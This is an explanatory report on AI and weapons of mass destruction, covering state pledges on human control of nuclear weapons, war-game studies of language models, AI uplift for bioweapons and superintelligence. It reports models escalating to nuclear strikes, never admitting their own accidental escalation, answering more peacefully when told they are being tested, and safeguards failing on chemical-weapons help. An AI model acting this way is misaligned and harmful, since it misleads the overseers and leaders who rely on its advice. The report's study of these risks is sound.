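Seven of the nine nuclear states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

| State | Statement | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
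| Britain and France | August 2022, with the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
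| Israel and North Korea | None listed | |

The American, British and French statements cover "informing" a decision, which could include assessing a warning. The statement China made with the United States covers only the decision itself, so a president could rely entirely on an AI's assessment of a warning and still keep the promise. India repeated its position at the UN in October 2026 and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

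Even the wider promises of human control are vague. The US Defense Department considers a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise a weapon's targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. SIPRI found that states have no shared understanding of these terms or of "meaningful human control". Russia objects to using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce human control.

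In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour. A year later, 75 countries made a similar demand at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but ETV Bharat reports that all nine nuclear states stayed away. The nuclear powers seem much more willing to make their own promises than to accept terms set by other countries.

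Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding agreement against automated launch, which members would also write into their own laws. Outsiders might be unable to verify compliance, but breaking the agreement would at least harm a member politically. The agreement would still allow AI to assess warnings of an attack, and a human with only minutes to judge the AI's assessment could easily make the wrong decision.

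Fail-safe reviews could address more of this problem. They are regular, independent examinations of how accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised actions could lead to nuclear use. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them to cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting as well as in nuclear command. She warns that AI undermines some assumptions of earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can show whether they work. A useful review would have to test officers and software together, in unfamiliar crises and with deliberately misleading data, and measure how often the officers rejected false alarms that the software reported with high confidence. Each country could do this without revealing secrets to rivals. But the experts in the 2024 survey thought it unlikely that every nuclear state would hold such reviews within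 a few years.

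## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

In simulated crises, AI models readily threaten nuclear strikes, but how often they carry them out depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch every time in one test and almost never in another. These experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Governments are more likely to consult such models than to let them decide on a launch.

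### Payne's 21 games

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), strategy professor Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

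The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a bigger gap between the steps meant a bigger gain. A lead of five points won the game. Each nuclear-level choice also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally raised by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
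| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, in a scenario whose prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

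### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne's most quoted figure, 95%, applies to both nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use. In 20 of the 21 games both sides made nuclear signals, and in 20 at least one side crossed the line he calls tactical use. News reports differ on what the figure counts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents it as a count of threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* presents it as a count of strikes.

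The second count, however, includes threats as well as strikes. It covers every step from 450 up, and at two of these, 850 and 950, a state only threatens to destroy cities. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. So at most three of the 20 games counted involved threats alone, and at least 17 games, or 81 per cent, involved an actual nuclear strike. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent, which is probably the average for individual players rather than for games.

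Counting by game also makes these choices look more common than they were, because a game with one strike in 40 turns counts the same as a game with ten. Payne found only 28 choices at 450 or above before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, choices at that level would make up only about 11 per cent of all choices.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when whichever side was ahead on territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the 450 line in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it crossed the line in all eight appearances and won six. In one game it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won with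 a limited nuclear strike. Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with a deadline as without one.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with a deadline also had more alarming prompts. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

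In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Each side did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being passive when attacked, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. The games ended in war 65 per cent of the time when the models did not know how many rounds there would be, and every time when they knew there would be exactly ten. Letting the models exchange messages when the number of rounds was unknown cut the rate to 42.5 per cent.

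Game theory predicts that a known end will have this effect. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so both sides should attack then. Since the peace will end then anyway, neither side has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline could therefore be ordinary strategic reasoning rather than hidden aggression. Real crises seldom have a fixed last turn, although a leader deciding whether to launch on warning may feel that the last turn is near.

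### Why no model surrendered

Eight of Payne's 30 steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most peaceful step they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or that they may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

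The rules offer a simpler explanation. A state that made a concession lost territory to any opponent on a higher step, and a state that surrendered lost the game. The prompts often included a warning that backing down would lose the state its allies or invite new challenges. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not count in deciding the winner. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a state could attack cities and still win if its opponent did not do the same that turn.

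In Fearon's model, bargaining leads to peace because war leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. Payne's rules left out much of that harm, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence of how an AI model would act if it were instructed to value survival or compromise. The same rules may help explain why deterrence worked badly, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

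### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test also found models willing to make threats, though less so, and found very little nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models to advise a state in 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, the state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The rest concerned arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each prompt to every model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

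In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. A model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
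| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Gemini recommended both restraint and nuclear use more often than any other model, so a single score for aggression would be misleading. A model's behaviour in a crisis also does little to predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the less forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against arms control agreements slightly more often than it recommended them. Every model advised against building a bomb at least 99 per cent of the time.

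The country affected the models' answers more than attempts to raise the pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that called the threat existential and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Some differences between countries may be sensible, since their real nuclear doctrines differ.

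### One model under different rules

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers under rules that made a launch very attractive. Only the state they advised had nuclear weapons, so there could be no retaliation, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt presented the crisis as an academic game in which the models' leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run, even when its side was certain to win without one.

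| Test | GPT-5.2's role | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Retaliation possible | Crossed the 450 line in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | Retaliation possible, defeat final | Crossed it in 8 of 8 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Varied crises, no score | Nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Touchent | Adviser | No retaliation, certain victory | Launch in all 90 English runs |

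These tests differ in several ways, so the table cannot show which rule mattered most. But it does rule out the simple explanation that GPT-5.2 is peaceful as an adviser and warlike as a leader.

Other models were less consistent in Touchent's game, and the language used could change their decisions. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied only the language he told the model to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

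### How people compare

Early studies suggested that language models escalate too easily. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead simulated nations while another model determined the consequences of their actions. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare.

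*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

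Later results are less one-sided. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds but diverged later. The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test. Human players would be a useful comparison because they would also know that nobody was going to die. If experts used nuclear weapons as often as the models did in Payne's game, the rules would be the likely cause. The models would look more dangerous if experts used nuclear weapons less often.

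Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but Payne points out that this record is short and that we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. Still, leaders can fear for their families and cities. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggests AI may not understand stakes as people do.

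A model's behavior also depends on its opponent. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, the crisis escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. A model that escalates against another model might behave differently against a human who was cautious or who bluffed.

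### Newer models and the effect of being tested

At least one study has tested models released since mid-2026 on questions of war, though not nuclear war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The average answer was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model gave a lower answer and the average fell to 7.

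The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in use. Presenting a crisis as a game could instead make a model look more aggressive than it would be in use. Touchent used a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about using nuclear weapons. A military adviser built on the same model may not behave as the model did in either test.

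In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. They argue that researchers still don't know what causes AI escalation and should find out. One way would be to keep the model and the crisis the same and change only the scoring, the deadline or the opponent.

### When a model advises a human

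When a model only advises, its inconsistency may matter more than its average answer. Jensen and colleagues found that on 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could bring a president very different advice. Asking repeatedly would expose the disagreement, but there may be little time for that in a crisis, and Zhao expects planners to rely more on AI when time is short.

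Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games in Payne's study, and the models tended to interpret their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, even though accidents could happen to either side. A model that made this mistake while advising a leader could convince them that a stray missile was the start of an attack. No model told its opponent that its own escalation had been an accident, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so.

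Models can also underestimate the risk of a nuclear strike. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a nuclear strike, citing its record of restraint, just before all-out nuclear war began. A human leader who trusted such a forecast might ignore a real warning.

No person received the models' advice in these tests, so its effect on a leader's decision is unknown. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models working together over longer exchanges. They also recommend testing the complete systems that governments plan to use, since a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version.

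## Does AI make war with biological or chemical weapons more likely?

AI probably makes biological and chemical attacks easier to plan, but there is less evidence that it helps beginners carry them out. In the only large laboratory trial, beginners using mid-2025 AI models did no better overall than beginners with only the internet. Newer models are more capable, and Anthropic judges that one of its own could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Whether such an attack would lead to war between states is more speculative, though governments have often retaliated for other attacks before investigators finished.

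### Why these weapons are harder to deter

Nuclear deterrence works best when the victim can tell who attacked and the attacker has cities to lose. A biological attack may meet neither condition. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a hundred died in the Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many the plot killed because other outbreaks were also spreading.

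Chemical attacks are easier to recognise than biological ones because victims usually fall ill quickly. After a nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain took eight days to accuse Russia, which denied responsibility.

Both kinds of weapon can harm the side that uses them. In 1915 the wind blew British poison gas back over British troops at the Battle of Loos, and a contagious germ could spread back to the country that released it. This risk gives governments a good reason not to use these weapons, but it may not deter a group that wants to kill indiscriminately.

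Biological and chemical weapons require far less industry than a nuclear bomb, but killing large numbers of people with them has proved difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use germs in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

### Fearon's forecast

James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, expects that AGI's most worrying effects on national security will be to spread biological and chemical weapons to individuals and small groups and to make propaganda more effective. He writes that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He thinks AGI might also make radiological weapons, and perhaps nuclear ones, easier to get.

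David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, points out in Transformer that few people who want to commit such an attack today have the skills for it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one person in ten million wants to commit one and 30,000 people have the skills. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.003. If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be three. A large increase in the number of capable people could therefore raise the risk even if nobody became more violent.

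Retaliation would do little to deter these people. A group that has no territory and whose members expect to die may have almost nothing to lose. The spread of skills would also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators might have to consider five thousand laboratories that could have made a germ instead of five. A state that would gain 20 from an attack and lose 200 from retaliation should hold back if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the victim will identify it. If having more suspects lowers that chance, the state might attack through a group it secretly supports and hope to escape blame.

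Fearon is slightly less worried about states, which have more to lose. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from small groups, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects controls to be much harder to enforce in biology, because the same research has enormous medical benefits.

### Tests of AI assistance

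AI does very well on written biology tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, while beginners with AI scored 28 per cent and recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours to solve biology problems on computers. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, although the AI alone often did better than the beginners using it.

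Laboratory work produced a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks representing the main stages of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

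So few people finished that the trial could not rule out AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI. The AI group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also uncertain.

There are two explanations for why AI helped so little, with different implications for newer models. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera argues that most of the work depends on hands-on experience that a chatbot cannot supply. But when the research groups SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations with AI, they found that it had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If wrong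 advice was the main obstacle, more accurate models could help beginners much more.

Olvera also points out that an attacker has to succeed at many steps. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is under 1 per cent. If two of the steps were certain to succeed, it would still be only about 3 per cent. However, this calculation assumes just one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance would be 39 per cent. The argument is therefore weaker for a well-funded group that can keep trying without being caught than for an impatient individual.

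### Newer models and expert users

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write instructions for making viruses and bacteria. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers with ample resources. By September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but was not certain.

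These are a company's judgements about its own products, so they are weaker evidence than a trial. But Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger, since its safeguards also block some legitimate research.

People with training may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. On a planning exercise in a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and there seems to be no published trial of experts doing the laboratory work with AI.

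AI might also help people use specialised biology software that normally requires an expert. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that many of seven leading models could choose suitable software about 80 per cent of the time. The models did worse when the question described a realistic project, and they operated the software unreliably. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy told The New York Times that ordinary chatbots had affected the danger relatively little so far, but that models trained directly on biological data could change this.

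There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This shows that the models' safeguards could fail, but not that the models gave anyone a new ability.

Safeguards are uneven. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants in Zhang reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from AI. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), scientists who test chatbots for AI companies told reporters that several chatbots had given detailed answers that could help someone plan an attack, and that one had added steps nobody had asked for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public and did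 not enable real harm. Users can often remove the safeguards altogether from models that anyone can download.

### Research linked to states

The clearest signs of possible misuse so far involve professional scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons. In one, virologists sought a state grant to study changes that could make a virus more dangerous, and planned to do the work at a military institute. The virus already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

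Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines. Even the scientists might not know the purpose of their research. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic blocked the grant request and banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform serving the virologists regained access within days.

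Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. All three governments deny it. The ban on biological weapons has no formal verification system, so outsiders struggle to settle such disputes. AI could add to the suspicion by speeding up research that looks threatening, even if its purpose is peaceful.

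There is no public evidence of an AI system starting a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### How fast defences work

Some defences can stop an attack before it begins. AI companies can restrict access to their models and look for misuse, and DNA suppliers can screen the customer and the requested sequence before filling an order. The United States recently imposed new rules on DNA orders, and biosecurity experts cautiously praised them, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Screening orders is less useful against someone who already has a germ or who finds a supplier that does not screen.

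Once an attack has happened, different defences take very different amounts of time:

| Response | Past case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an outbreak | First known Covid-19 patients fall ill to China's report of a cluster, December 2019 | About three weeks |
| Designing a vaccine | Publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome to Moderna's design, January 2020 | Two days |
| Testing and authorising a vaccine | Publication of the genome to Britain's first authorisation, December 2020 | Almost 11 months |
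| Identifying a chemical attacker | Salisbury poisoning to Britain's accusation, 2018 | Eight days |
| Identifying a biological attacker | Anthrax letters in the United States to the end of the FBI's investigation, 2001–2010 | More than eight years |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so AI can do little to shorten that step. It would help more by speeding up trials and manufacturing, or by allowing researchers to prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

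Even that could be too slow on its own. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and the number infected doubles every five days. After 100 days, about 105 million people would have been infected if nobody took precautions. If isolation, masks and testing slowed the doubling time to 20 days from the start, the figure would be 3,200. Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier would also mean that only one-sixteenth as many people had been infected when the response began.

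AI could help here by finding unusual germs in sewage or hospital samples. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural and AI-designed germs without an internet connection, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and prevent misuse. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States, by contrast, has cut some funding for biological defence, and important government posts remain empty, SFist reports.

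Vaccines would not help against a chemical attack, and people may need masks or antidotes within minutes. But chemicals do not spread from person to person, so one attack would not grow into a worldwide disaster even if the response were slow.

### From an attack to a war

A small group's attack could lead to a war between states if the victim blamed a foreign government. There is good evidence that terrorism can have this effect. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck targets there 15 days after the attack.

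Governments have also retaliated for chemical attacks before an international investigation was complete. In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after a sarin attack killed dozens of people. International investigators took more than six months to conclude that the Syrian government was responsible, as the United States had claimed. If the claim had been wrong, their finding would have come too late to prevent the strike.

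Suspicion for a biological attack can fall on the wrong country. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, some American officials and journalists at first suspected Iraq. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had acted alone, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence could not prove this by itself. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations of the letters while arguing that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. The letters helped make the danger seem real, though they did not cause the invasion that followed.

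AI could help investigators trace a biological attack by comparing the germ used with thousands of known samples. In a report summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US officials and other experts, warns that AI could also design a germ that existing methods cannot trace. The commission thinks the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack.

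Uncertainty can also restrain governments. Experts still disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic began. Some American leaders blamed a Chinese laboratory, but no country went to war over it. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain expelled Russian diplomats but did not attack Russia. A deliberate attack that killed many thousands of people would create far more pressure to retaliate, but no modern case shows what a government would do.

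The chance of nuclear war from this route may be small even if the attacks are large. Suppose that after an attack on a nuclear power, there is a 10 per cent chance that it wrongly blames another nuclear power, then a 20 per cent chance that it retaliates with force, and then a 5 per cent chance that the fighting becomes nuclear. The chance of nuclear war would then be 0.1 per cent per attack. During a crisis over Taiwan, the three chances might be 50, 50 and 20 per cent, which would give 5 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the timing of an attack could matter more than its size.

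A suspected weapons programme can also lead to war without a biological or chemical attack, as it did in Iraq. Colin Powell's case for invading relied partly on an informant's claim that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The informant later admitted he had made it up. AI-assisted research that outsiders cannot check could lead to similar claims.

Weak states might also adopt biological weapons as a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent, though this is more speculative. Iraq came close to doing this before the 1991 Gulf War. Its officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had advance permission to fire biological and chemical warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. But Iraq had never admitted having the biological warheads, which made them a poor deterrent. Announcing them would have revealed a banned programme and given Iraq's enemies another reason to attack.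 AI might make such an arsenal easier to build, but it could also help the other side develop a vaccine, which would leave the arsenal with little value as a deterrent.

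## Would the danger end once superintelligence exists?

Superintelligence would not by itself end the danger of nuclear, biological or chemical war. If one power became too strong for anyone to fight, such wars might almost disappear. But nuclear-armed rivals might refuse to submit, and the peace could be a lasting dictatorship. If several powers had superintelligence, they would probably still rely on deterrence, while new weapons kept threatening to undermine it. If AI escaped human control, people might have to fight it, or it might defeat them without a war.

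### One power that nobody can fight

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will completely dominate everyone else. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a two- or three-year lead in AI would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

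Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weak evidence of how China or Russia would fare. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against them, because better sensors would find their submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage their weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. But if the three that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities.

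Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, though he does not want the United States to conquer the world. He models this on how the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and ultimately relying on its military power. But that bargain was with countries that had no nuclear weapons. It let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs, and nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power by force.

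Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues explains why such a power might not submit. If the stronger side threatened something the weaker side cared about enough, the weaker side could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. Much would depend on what the stronger side demanded. Suppose a nuclear power values its present position at 0, nuclear war at −160 and the loss of its independence at −400. It would rather fight than give up its independence, even if nuclear war were certain. But if the stronger side only demanded inspections of its AI projects, and it valued accepting them at −40, it would refuse only if it thought the chance of refusal leading to war was below 25 per cent.

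The weaker side would also have to believe that the demands would stop there. If it saw more than a one-in-three chance that the leader would later take away its independence, accepting the inspections would look worse to it than nuclear war. So the leader would need a way to bind itself to the deal. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States either to intimidate China into accepting American rules or to overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and they doubt it could easily do either.

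In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the most complete form of dominance, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls important matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and only kept the peace.

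A singleton could stop arms races, something Bostrom thinks may be impossible in a world of many independent powers. But a singleton is by definition a power that nobody can challenge, which leaves open whether a real government could reach that position without a nuclear war. Bostrom warns that trying to create one by force could be dangerous while opponents are still powerful. He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, and that a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

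### What peace under one power would cost

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". Today, people can leave a badly governed country, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can serve as examples. None of this would be possible if a single bad government ruled everyone.

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might turn against them. Robots that obeyed one leader would remove the risk of revolt by those forces, and AI could monitor every citizen for disloyalty. He gives this as a reason to beat China to superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator in the United States.

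A ruler like this might fight no wars and still kill people with chemical or biological weapons. The Syrian government killed people with chemical weapons during its civil war. Counting only wars would understate the danger in such a world.

For the yearly risk of war to fall, the leading power would have to disarm its nuclear rivals or win them over. It would also have to prevent its own factions from fighting over the AI and stop small groups from making deadly germs. Bostrom thinks a singleton, a single power with final authority over the world, might then last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

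A weaker kind of dominance could end quickly. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the most important ideas from American AI companies unless they improve their security.

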